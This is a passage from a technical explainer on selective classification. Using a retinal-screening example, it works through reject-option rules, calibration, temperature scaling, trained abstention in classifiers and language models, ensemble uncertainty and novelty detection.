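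For the service, the limit is 1,000 / 110, or about 9.09 units. At that review cost, the two thresholds meet at $p = 1/11$, where clearing and flagging both have an expected cost of 9.09. If the software always makes the decision with the lower expected cost, no photograph has an expected cost above 9.09, so a review that costs more than this can never reduce the expected cost. Setting both error costs to 1 gives the limit of one half again.

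These formulas assume a review costs the same for every patient. Hendrickx and colleagues note that most of the literature makes this assumption, although the cost may vary in reality. Guan describes a cost model with a separate rejection cost for each class, which would let the service include the harm of waiting. If the delay costs a sick patient 4 units on top of the grader's time, a review costs $1 + 4p$ on average. The lower threshold hardly moves, from 0.010 to 0.0104, but the upper one falls from 0.90 to 0.64. Patients who are probably sick should therefore get their appointment straight away instead of waiting for a grader to confirm the software's finding.

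The width of the band doesn't determine how many photographs fall into it. For that, the designer needs to know how the patients are spread. Suppose the day's 1,000 photographs are as follows, with known probabilities:

| Photographs | Chance of disease | Better automatic decision | Expected cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 0.3% | Clear | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2% | Clear | 2 |
| 60 | 5% | Clear | 5 |
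| 40 | 40% | Flag | 6 |
| 40 | 97% | Flag | 0.3 |

When a review costs 1 unit, the software decides the 800 photographs in the top and bottom rows and refers the other 200 to the grader. The expected cost for the day is 240 units from errors and 200 from reviews, or 440 in total. Software that never abstained would cost 980 units, and sending every photograph to the grader would cost 1,000. If a review costs 3 units, the service should also clear the patients with a 2% chance of disease without review, which brings the total to 740. Keeping the old thresholds would bring it to 840.

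### Setting a limit instead of a price

Some designers can't assign a cost to a rejection. Franc, Prusa and Voracek, in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, mention cases where errors and rejections have different physical units. In the screening service, errors are measured in lost sight and rejections in minutes of a grader's time. They compare the cost-based formulation with two others that don't require a rejection cost, and credit those two to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek on two-class problems.

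In the *bounded-improvement* formulation, the designer fixes the largest acceptable selective risk, $\lambda$, and maximises coverage:

$$\max\ \phi \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \le \lambda$$

In the *bounded-abstention* formulation, a version of which Chow had already used in 1957, the designer fixes the smallest acceptable coverage, $\omega$, and minimises selective risk:

$$\min\ R \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi \ge \omega$$

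Kashani Motlagh and colleagues give everyday examples of both. A classifier might have to be right on at least 95% of the cases it accepts while accepting as many as it can, or to accept at least 90% of cases while being right as often as it can.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved that all three formulations have the same kind of solution. The classifier returns the class with the lowest expected loss, and the system accepts or rejects that answer according to its conditional risk $\rho(x)$, the expected loss of the prediction on that particular input. With $g(x)$ now standing for the probability of accepting the input, the rule is

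$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \rho(x) < \alpha \\ \nu & \text{if } \rho(x) = \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } \rho(x) > \alpha \end{cases}$$

In the cost-based formulation, the threshold $\alpha$ is the cost of a rejection. In the other two formulations, $\alpha$ and $\nu$ depend on the limit the designer chose and on how the inputs are distributed. For the retinal service, the risk $\rho(x)$ is the smaller of $100p$ and $10(1 - p)$, so a threshold of 1 on the risk is equivalent to thresholds of 0.01 and 0.90 on the probability $p$.

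When coverage is fixed, a system minimizes selective risk by accepting only photographs whose conditional risk is below a threshold. Suppose a system accepts a photograph with a conditional risk of 5 and rejects one with a risk of 2. Swapping them lowers the selective risk without changing coverage, so the system was not optimal. A swap can improve any system except one that accepts the photographs with the lowest risk first.

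When the selective risk has a fixed limit, the system can accept some photographs above the limit if safer ones offset them. Suppose the limit is an average expected loss of 0.4 units per accepted photograph. The 800 photographs with a risk of 0.3 are each 0.1 below the limit, which leaves a total margin of 80 units. The next safest are the 100 photographs with a 2% chance of disease. Each has a risk of 2, which is 1.6 above the limit, so the margin is enough to accept 50 of them. The system then accepts 850 photographs with a total expected loss of 340 units, or exactly 0.4 each.

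A designer who instead required 85% coverage would arrive at the same system, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\nu = 0.5$. A designer who set the cost of a review at 2 units could also arrive at it, because at that cost it makes no difference whether the software or the grader handles the photographs with a 2% chance.

The theorem requires that the designer know the joint distribution of inputs and classes, and that a solution exist. In the example, a limit of 0.2 units has no solution because every photograph has a risk of at least 0.3. The classifier doesn't have to be the best possible one. If the service bought a classifier that it can't alter, the best rejection rule is still a threshold on conditional risk, but the risk must be the true expected loss of that classifier's answers.

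Ties, where an input's risk equals the threshold, don't matter in the cost-based formulation because accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost. With a limit on risk or coverage, the system may have to accept tied cases at random, as it does with half of the photographs at 2%. Randomising is unnecessary if risk varies continuously, so that no single value has a positive share of the inputs.

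A hospital may find it hard to defend using a coin toss to decide which of two equally risky patients a human examines. Sending all 100 tied photographs to the grader would avoid the coin toss. Coverage would fall from 85% to 80% and the average loss would fall to 0.3, which meets the risk limit but breaks the coverage limit. If staffing sets the coverage limit, the service could instead break ties by something relevant, such as how long ago the patient was last examined.

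### Choosing a formulation for a safety-critical system

The three formulations can produce the same system for one mix of patients and different systems when the mix changes. Suppose a clinic with older patients joins the service, and 200 photographs with a 5% chance of disease replace 200 of those with a 0.3% chance. The designer then recalculates the thresholds.

| What the designer fixed | Reviews before | Reviews after | Average loss on accepted cases before | After |
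|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review price of 1 unit | 200 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average loss of at most 0.4 | 150 | about 360 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coverage of at least 85% | 150 | 150 | 0.40 | 1.33 |

When cases get harder, a fixed cost per review or a fixed risk limit means more work for the graders. With fixed coverage, known as bounded abstention, the number of reviews stays at 150 and the average loss more than triples. Bounded abstention suits a limited staff, but in a safety-critical system it ties the acceptable level of harm to the staff budget. It makes more sense to work out how many reviews safety requires, and then hire enough graders or take fewer patients.

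A limit on selective risk fits the way people usually state safety requirements, such as a maximum error rate, but it applies only to the average risk of the accepted cases. In the example, the limit was 0.4 units, but the system accepted 50 photographs with a risk of 2, five times as high. Adding easy cases can also let the system accept more hard ones. If the service took on another 800 patients with a risk of 0.3, the budget would double from 80 to 160 units, which is enough to accept all 100 photographs with a 2% chance of disease. Half of those 100 patients previously had a human review, and now none would, although their eyes and photographs are the same. The cost-based rule avoids this problem because each decision depends only on that patient's probabilities and the costs of error and review.

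The cost-based rule does need those costs, and they are very hard to set. In Guan's example of cancer diagnosis, missed and mistaken diagnoses both cause physical and mental suffering, and their costs are usually unknown and unequal. Costs can also change after engineers have built the system. Still, the rule often needs less precision than it seems to. For the day's photographs above, the decisions are the same whenever a missed disease costs between 50 and 333 times as much as a review. A designer can calculate such a range and ask clinicians whether the true cost plausibly lies outside it, which is easier than asking them for the cost itself.

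Both constrained formulations avoid setting a penalty for rejection, but they also use a loss function, so someone must still decide how harmful each kind of error is. A system that minimised the error rate would rank clearing a patient with a 5% chance of disease above flagging one with a 93% chance, because the first decision has a 5% chance of being wrong and the second has a 7% chance. Under the service's penalties, however, clearing the first patient has an expected loss of 5 units, compared with 0.7 for flagging the second.

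Guan sets separate limits on the share of sick and of healthy patients that the system may reject, then searches for pairs of thresholds that keep both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate low. The search returns a set of pairs, none of which is worse than another on both rates. Guan reports lower expected costs than earlier methods when the costs were known, and better trade-offs when they weren't. Someone still has to weigh misses against false alarms to choose a pair. Clinicians may find that easier when they can see the actual rates than when they have to work with an abstract cost.

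A limit on risk or coverage likewise implies a cost for each review. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, by Franc and Prusa, derives an explicit relation between the reject cost and the target risk, so a designer who sets one has implicitly set the other. In the example, requiring 85% coverage implies a review cost of 2 units, a fiftieth of the cost of a missed disease. If the service actually puts the cost of a review at 1 unit, it is forgoing reviews that would prevent twice as much harm as they cost. A designer who prefers to start from a limit can still check it by calculating the review cost it implies.

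Kashani Motlagh and colleagues object that all three formulations require the user to supply a number, and propose a rule that needs neither a cost nor a target. Their system may reject a group of cases only if the classifier's accuracy on that group is no higher than a fair coin could plausibly achieve. Among the groups that qualify, it rejects the one whose removal leaves the highest accuracy on the accepted cases.

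This avoids wasting reviews on correct answers, but it is unsuitable when errors cost much more than reviews. Of the 200 photographs that the cost-based rule sends to the grader, the more probable class would be right on about 179, so the test would rule out rejecting them as a group. Yet reviewing them saves 540 units a day. The method also still requires the user to set a number, the strictness of the coin test.

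The cost-based rule is therefore the best starting point for the screening service, with a range of cost estimates instead of a single figure. The service can check the result against a separate limit on missed disease.

### The assumption of known probabilities

The analysis so far assumes the true class probabilities are known, but a real classifier only estimates them. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule isn't appropriate for scores estimated from data, and favour methods that set the thresholds using the classifier's observed errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimated probabilities stop Chow's rule from giving the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

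Small errors in the reported probability matter particularly for the screening service because its lower threshold is so close to zero. Suppose the software reports a 0.8% chance of disease for photographs whose true rate is 2%. It clears those patients at an expected cost of 2 units each, when a review would have cost 1. An error of the same size near the middle of the scale, such as 50% reported as 48.8%, would not change the decision.

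If the software consistently understates the risk, the service can correct this by lowering the threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek showed that the best rule needs only a score that ranks inputs in the same order as the exact conditional risk, provided that the designer sets the threshold to match. Errors in the order are harder to correct. If the software reports 0.8% both for photographs with a true rate of 0.3% and for others with a true rate of 2%, no threshold can separate them. The service has to either review all of them or clear patients whom the grader should have seen.

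## Scoring data uncertainty from class probabilities

The screening service clears, flags or refers a patient according to a probability of disease that the classifier itself supplies. In a neural network, the last layer computes one number for each class, called a logit, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$, then

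$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Training normally rewards the network for giving a high probability to the labeled class. When near-identical photographs have different labels, the network does best by matching the proportions of those labels. If 40 of 100 photographs with the same faint red dot come from sick patients, it should give each a 40% probability of disease. The class probabilities therefore express data uncertainty.

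### Three scores from one prediction

Suppose a version of the software distinguishes between no disease, early disease and advanced disease, and computes logits of 2, 1 and −1 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

The largest probability is 0.705. The margin, which is the difference between the top two, is about 0.45. The entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes:

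$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j = 0.246 + 0.350 + 0.118 = 0.714$$

Entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when the three classes are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so a system that scores photographs by entropy accepts those with the lowest values.

With two classes, all three scores put photographs in the same order. With more classes they can disagree, as photographs B and C show:

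| Photograph | No disease | Early | Advanced | Largest | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 1.07 |

The largest probability and the entropy both rank B above C, but the margin reverses the order. If all errors are equally bad and the probabilities are correct, the largest probability is the right score to use, according to Chow's rule.

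None of the three scores suits the screening service. Photograph B looks uncertain on all of them, but the patient has a 99% chance of disease, and the only doubt is about the stage. Flagging that patient has an expected cost of 0.1 units, well below the cost of a review. When errors have different costs, the service should add up the probabilities of the classes that lead to the same decision and use the expected cost as its score.

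### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be badly calibrated, so that answers with 90% confidence are right much less than 90% of the time. It can also rank inputs badly, so that some wrong answers score higher than correct ones. A cost-based threshold needs calibration because it compares the probability with a cost. A rule that fixes coverage needs only a good ranking because it accepts a set share of cases, such as the top 70%, whatever their scores are.

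Suppose a classifier gives ten photographs scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92, and is wrong on the last three. Every correct answer scores higher than every error, so with coverage fixed at 70%, the system accepts the seven correct answers and none of the errors. But the average score is 0.96, while only 70% of the answers are right. If an error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.1, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.90, and the system accepts all ten answers for a total loss of 3, compared with 0.3 if it had sent only the last three for review.

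Suppose another classifier gives the same answers but scores every photograph 0.70. It is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of its answers are right, but its scores don't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Chow's rule rejects every photograph, for a loss of 1. That is still lower than the loss of the first classifier, which ranks its answers perfectly but on the wrong scale. A designer with labeled cases could repair the first classifier by moving its threshold to 0.95, but no threshold would repair the second.

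The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. For the first classifier, with all ten scores in one group, it is 0.96 − 0.70 = 0.26. For the second, it is 0. A designer who used only this measure would pick the second classifier, even though its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

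Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) point out in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that selective classifiers can be more accurate on average but still accept wrong predictions made with high confidence.

### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to calibrate a finished network. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying softmax:

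$$p_j^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_j / T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k / T}}$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit labeled cases held back from training. A value above 1 makes an overconfident network less confident. With $T = 2$, the probabilities for photograph A change from 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 to 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes.

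This can change many decisions under a cost-based rule. Suppose the two-class software needs $T = 1.5$. This raises one patient's stated chance of disease from 0.5% to 2.9%, above the 1% limit for clearing, and lowers another's from 95% to 88%, below the 90% limit for flagging. Both patients now go to the grader.

If the service fixes coverage instead, the same correction doesn't change which photographs the system accepts. With two classes, the confidence score is $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/T})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the larger and the smaller logit. A photograph with a larger $\Delta$ has a higher score at every temperature, so the photographs stay in the same order.

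With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs are ranked. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. The first has the higher score at $T = 1$, 0.576 against 0.512, but the second has the higher score at $T = 3$, 0.428 against 0.411. They argue that such swaps are very rare because the two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't seem to follow, since any pair whose scores cross between 1 and the fitted temperature will change places. Their experiments, in which temperature scaling made little difference to the ranking, are better evidence.

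*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* treats this sensitivity to scale as a fault of softmax scores and proposes two margin-inspired scores computed from the raw logits. In the example above, the differences between the top two logits are 1 and 0.1. Dividing every logit by 3 shrinks both differences but keeps their order.

Temperature scaling also can't fix errors that differ between groups of patients, because it adjusts only one number. Suppose the software is 90% confident about each of 1,000 photographs, half from an old camera and half from a new one. It is right on 80% of the old camera's photographs and all of the new one's. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so it looks calibrated and seems to need no correction. If the service accepts half of the photographs, it can't use this score to choose which half, and a random choice would include about 50 errors. With a score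 that accounted for the camera, the service could accept only the new camera's photographs and avoid those errors.

Rabanser and Papernot describe a way to look for such hidden patterns. The engineer trains a second, small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. On CIFAR-10, the second network was barely better. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it was a good deal better than both the plain and the temperature-scaled scores, and the improvement was even larger on photographs of 196 types of car.

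Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, so the system can no longer order the cases within that range. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for selective classification, and against methods that adjust the logits of each class separately. They cite 2024 experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both kinds of method worsened the ranking.

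### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

An ideal selective classifier would accept all its correct answers before any of its wrong ones. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a / c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap as this ideal accuracy minus the system's actual accuracy at the same coverage. The classifier in the first ten-photograph example was right on seven photographs, so $a = 0.7$. At 70% coverage it accepted one error, for an accuracy of 86% and a gap of 14 percentage points. At 90% coverage the gap was zero, because the one photograph it rejected was an error.

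They attribute the gap to five causes:

- noise in the labels, or classes that overlap, so that no classifier could always be right
- a model too simple to match the best possible classifier
- a score that ranks inputs in the wrong order
- chance variation in a finite test set
- practical problems, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift

Let $\eta(x)$ be the true chance that the classifier's answer on input $x$ is right. The ranking error at coverage $c$ is the average of $\eta$ over the fraction $c$ of inputs with the highest $\eta$, minus its average over the inputs the system accepts. If all the faint red dots have the same $\eta$, their ranking error is zero, even though some of the accepted answers will be wrong. The ideal classifier would identify which dots are bleeds, which no score computed from the picture can do.

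Rabanser and Papernot prove a theorem that the gap is at most the sum of these terms, but their definition of the second term is flawed because it compares the chance that the classifier is right with the chance of one particular class, here disease. Suppose every patient has a 10% chance of disease and the classifier flags everyone. At 10% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 10%, a gap of 0.9, but the first three terms as defined add up to only 0.1. Comparing the classifier with the best possible one instead restores the inequality, but then the first two terms alone equal the whole error rate on the accepted cases. The list is useful for diagnosing a classifier's problems, but its terms don't add up to the gap.

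The experiments don't depend on the theorem. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot compared four scores on three networks of increasing size. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which corrects doubtful labels during training, reduced the gap slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it the most. The gap also shrank with larger networks and grew with noisier images.

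They found the same pattern in a small test on two versions of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, answering multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the smaller version averaged 10.7 percentage points below the ideal across all coverage levels, and the larger one 8.2. The smaller version's gap was 1.8 points on the quarter of questions they classed as easiest and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter. They sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are clear but that models find hard.

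This analysis treats every error as equally bad, and Rabanser and Papernot say it would need extending for settings where some errors are worse than others. A retinal service could have a small gap on their measure even if most of its errors on the cases it accepts were missed diseases.

### Training the rejection into the network

Instead of scoring a finished classifier, an engineer can train a network to reject. The best-known example is SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019. As *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes it, a shared network feeds three outputs: a prediction $h(x)$, a selection score $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary prediction used only in training. For $m$ training examples and a target coverage $c$, the network minimizes

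$$\alpha \left[ \frac{\sum_i \ell(h(x_i), y_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \hat\phi)^2 \right] + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat\phi = \frac{1}{m} \sum_i g(x_i)$$

The fraction is the selective risk, with the losses weighted by $g$. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes coverage that is too low. $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the unweighted average loss of the auxiliary prediction on all examples, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

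If four photographs have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, the target coverage is 0.8 and $\lambda = 32$, accepting all four gives a selective risk of 0.9 and no penalty. Rejecting the last one lowers the risk to 0.2 and the coverage to 0.75, for a penalty of 32 × 0.05² = 0.08 and a total of 0.28. Accepting only the first would lower the risk to 0.1 but raise the penalty to 9.68. The network therefore learns to reject the hardest photograph and keep the rest. The auxiliary output trains the shared layers on the rejected photograph too, because they could otherwise overfit to the easy ones.

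Deep Gamblers, another method from 2019, adds "abstain" as an extra class and treats the class probabilities as bets during training. Money on the right class pays out at fixed odds, money on a wrong class is lost, and money on "abstain" comes back unchanged.

Both methods at first seemed to reject better than a threshold on the largest class probability. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) collected published error rates on CIFAR-10. At 90% coverage, the ordinary threshold had an error rate of 2.89%, SelectiveNet 2.43%, Deep Gamblers 2.19% and self-adaptive training 1.93%. The same data include error rates at full coverage, which make it possible to count how many errors the rejections removed per 1,000 images:

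| Method | Errors with no rejection | Errors among the 900 accepted | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on largest probability | 68 | 26 | 42 |
| Deep Gamblers | 61 | 20 | 41 |
| Self-adaptive training | 61 | 17 | 43 |

The last column is calculated from the unrounded rates. Each method rejected 100 images and caught about 42 errors. The trained methods ended with fewer errors mostly because they started with fewer. Their ranking may also be slightly better, since catching 42 errors out of 61 is somewhat harder than catching 42 out of 68. The comparison omits SelectiveNet because its listed error rate at full coverage is identical to the ordinary network's and probably describes that network.

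Feng and co-authors (2023) found through direct experiments that SelectiveNet and similar methods owed their advantage to a classifier that generalized better, not to the selection mechanism. When they kept the trained networks but ranked inputs by the class probabilities, the results improved at every coverage level and on every dataset they tried. An engineer can therefore train a classifier this way, ignore the trained rejection output, and set a threshold on the class probabilities.

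### Abstention by language models

Designers of large language models face the same choice. They can put a threshold on a confidence score for each answer, or train the model to reply that it doesn't know. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

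Getting a confidence score from a language model is harder than getting one from a classifier. A language model applies softmax at each step to choose the next word or part of a word, so it has no single probability for a whole answer. The same answer can also be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It is Paris". One solution, semantic entropy, is to generate several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. With ten answers, the entropy is 0 if all of them mean Paris and 0.80 if seven mean Paris, two Lyon and one Nice.

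For the trained approach, Zhang and colleagues mainly used TruthRL, which rewards the model with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They set the threshold of the other approach so that both answered the same share of questions, then split the error rate $r$ at coverage $c$ into parts:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1 - c}{c}\, G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate without abstention. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions on questions that the original model got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered.

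Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 300 answers, of which 240 are wrong. The remaining 700 answers include 160 errors, an error rate of 22.9%. If training corrected a net 35 of those errors, the rate would fall to 17.9% even though the threshold withheld the same answers.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar. With a simple score based on the average probability of the words in the answer, 59.5% of the abstentions were on wrong answers. The figure was 84.6% with semantic entropy and 84.3% with TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of about 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues note the parallel with Feng and co-authors' result for classifiers.

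They then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterwards. The confidence score came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal values to predict whether the model's answer is right. At matched coverage, the threshold approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points below those of two other trained methods. However, it beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons, and its whole average advantage over TruthRL came from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. On the other two models, its average error rate was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's.

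The clearer benefit of a threshold is control, because it can be set anywhere. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 required retraining, and it moved coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. But training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, so an engineer who retrains a model should also refit the probe. These results come from small models and a narrow test of short factual questions.

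A model that reasons step by step can also abstain partway through. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, at each point in the text, the chance that the final answer will be correct. The model stops when that chance falls below the value of abstaining. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this rule applies Chow's threshold repeatedly. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, abstaining on 90% of them raised a model's accuracy on those it answered from 16% to 64%, compared with 34% for the other methods. Per 1,000 problems, abstaining reduced wrong answers from 840 to 36 and correct answers from 160 to 64.

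### High confidence without data

All scores computed from class probabilities share a limitation that better calibration doesn't remove. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2, 1 and −1 give the same probabilities as logits of −8, −9 and −11. If a network responds weakly to every class because the photograph is unusual, the probabilities don't show it. When an unusual input scales up the logits, confidence rises. Tripling the logits of photograph A raises its largest probability from 0.705 to 0.95.

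Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on artificially distorted images and on a cancer-detection task using tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The gap between the classifiers' performance and the ideal widened in both tests, and on the distorted images it grew with the severity of the distortion. Rabanser and Papernot describe the classifiers as "over-confidently wrong". The hospital test most closely resembles the retinal service's situation when a new clinic joins.

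Temperature scaling can't solve this. In the earlier dirty-lens example, it takes a temperature of about 7 to bring the speck's probability of disease just below the 0.90 threshold. That temperature also lowers the probability for a real spot with a darkness of 9 from 0.98 to 0.64. The speck still ranks above the real spot, as it would at any temperature. To catch the speck, the service needs a novelty detector or a measure of model uncertainty, such as disagreement among separately trained networks.

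## Scoring model uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers that fit the same training photographs equally well can still classify a new one differently, and a single network's class probabilities don't show this. An engineer can detect these differences by training several networks for the same task and comparing their predictions.

### Disagreement among several models

The standard method is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting values. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the networks agree near the training examples and diverge far from them, so their disagreement can stand in for model uncertainty. MC-Dropout, which needs less compute, runs one network several times with random parts switched off, but the paper notes that this method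 often underestimates uncertainty.

Entropy gives a way to measure the disagreement. Let $p^m$ be the class probabilities from member $m$ of an ensemble with $M$ members, and $\bar p$ their average. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, write the standard decomposition as

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p^m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

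The left side, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' entropies estimates data uncertainty, and the last term, the mutual information, estimates model uncertainty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same.

Suppose the screening service trains five networks and runs them on three photographs. The first shows a faint red dot of a kind that turns out to be disease in half of patients, and the training set contains hundreds of similar dots. The second shows a pale scar, which appears only a handful of times in the training set. The third comes from a new camera that tints every picture red, and the training set contains nothing like it. Entropy is measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms, so a two-class prediction has at most 1 bit.

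| Photograph | Members' probabilities of disease | Average | Total | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red dot | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pale scar | 0.99, 0.99, 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Red tint | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

For the scar, the four confident members have an entropy of 0.081 bits each and the undecided one has 1 bit, so the average is (4 × 0.081 + 1) / 5 = 0.26 bits. The remaining 0.74 bits come from disagreement among the members.

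The red dot and the scar have the same average probability, so any score computed from that average is the same for both, but the decomposition separates them. All five networks have learned that the dot means disease half the time, and a sixth would give the same answer. On the scar, four of the five networks give nearly certain but conflicting predictions, so at least two must be badly wrong. More labeled photographs of scars would probably resolve the disagreement.

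Five networks take roughly five times as much training and memory as one, which is manageable for a retinal classifier but can be prohibitive for a model with billions of parameters. Turkoglu and colleagues propose an ensemble that needs less of both because it starts from one pretrained network. They factor each of the network's weight matrices into a set of directions and a strength for each direction, freeze the directions, and train a separate set of strengths for each member. This adds less than 1% to the number of parameters, and they report results comparable to those of a full ensemble. However, because the members have the same frozen directions, they may make the same mistakes, and comparing their predictions can't reveal a mistake they all make.

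### Agreement without evidence

The red-tinted photograph is an example of such a mistake. All five networks give it a 99% chance of disease, so the mutual information is zero and the total uncertainty is very low. But none of them was trained on a photograph like it, so the training data don't support the answer. If 2% of the new clinic's patients are sick and the camera makes every eye look diseased, the average loss per flag is 9.8 units, compared with the 0.1 units calculated from the networks' probabilities.

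Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show that this kind of measure is zero exactly when all the members give the same probabilities. It therefore measures how much those probabilities vary between members, and the amount of evidence behind them matters only if it affects that variation. Networks with the same design, training set and learning algorithm have similar inductive biases, so they may well extrapolate in the same way.

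The speck of dirt on the lens shows how this can happen. Suppose five versions of the one-feature classifier have slightly different slopes, from 0.8 to 1.2, and midpoints, from 4.6 to 5.4. For a spot with a darkness of 5.2, in the middle of the training data, their probabilities of disease range from 0.44 to 0.62. For the speck, with a darkness of 20, all five are above 0.99999. The method relies on members disagreeing more where there are no training examples, but here they disagree less.

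Large neural networks are more flexible than this formula and often disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but they are not guaranteed to. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) object to the common claim that epistemic uncertainty rises with distance from the training data, and call its implications misleading. A designer who needs to know whether an input is familiar has to check that directly.

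### Checking whether an input is familiar

Novelty detection, which most of the literature calls out-of-distribution detection, usually relies on density or distance. A density check estimates how common inputs similar to a new one were in the training data and rejects the new input if the estimate is below a threshold. A distance check rejects the new input if it is too far from the training examples.

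Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that neither density nor distance is the ideal score. If the designer knew how the unfamiliar inputs were distributed, the best way to tell them from familiar ones would be a threshold on the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the density of the unfamiliar inputs and $p_{\text{train}}$ that of the training inputs. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs for the same number of false alarms. A minimum-density check is equivalent to this only if the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space.

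Unfamiliar inputs usually aren't spread evenly. Suppose 40% of the new camera's photographs fall in a high range of redness that contains 10% of the training photographs, while a less red range of the same width contains 1% of each. The ratio of the new camera's share to the training share is 4 in the redder range and 1 in the other, so the ideal check would reject the redder photographs first. A density check rejects the less red photographs first, because they were rarer in training. The designer could estimate the ratio from a sample of the new camera's photographs, but a safety filter also has to work on cameras that nobody has thought of yet.

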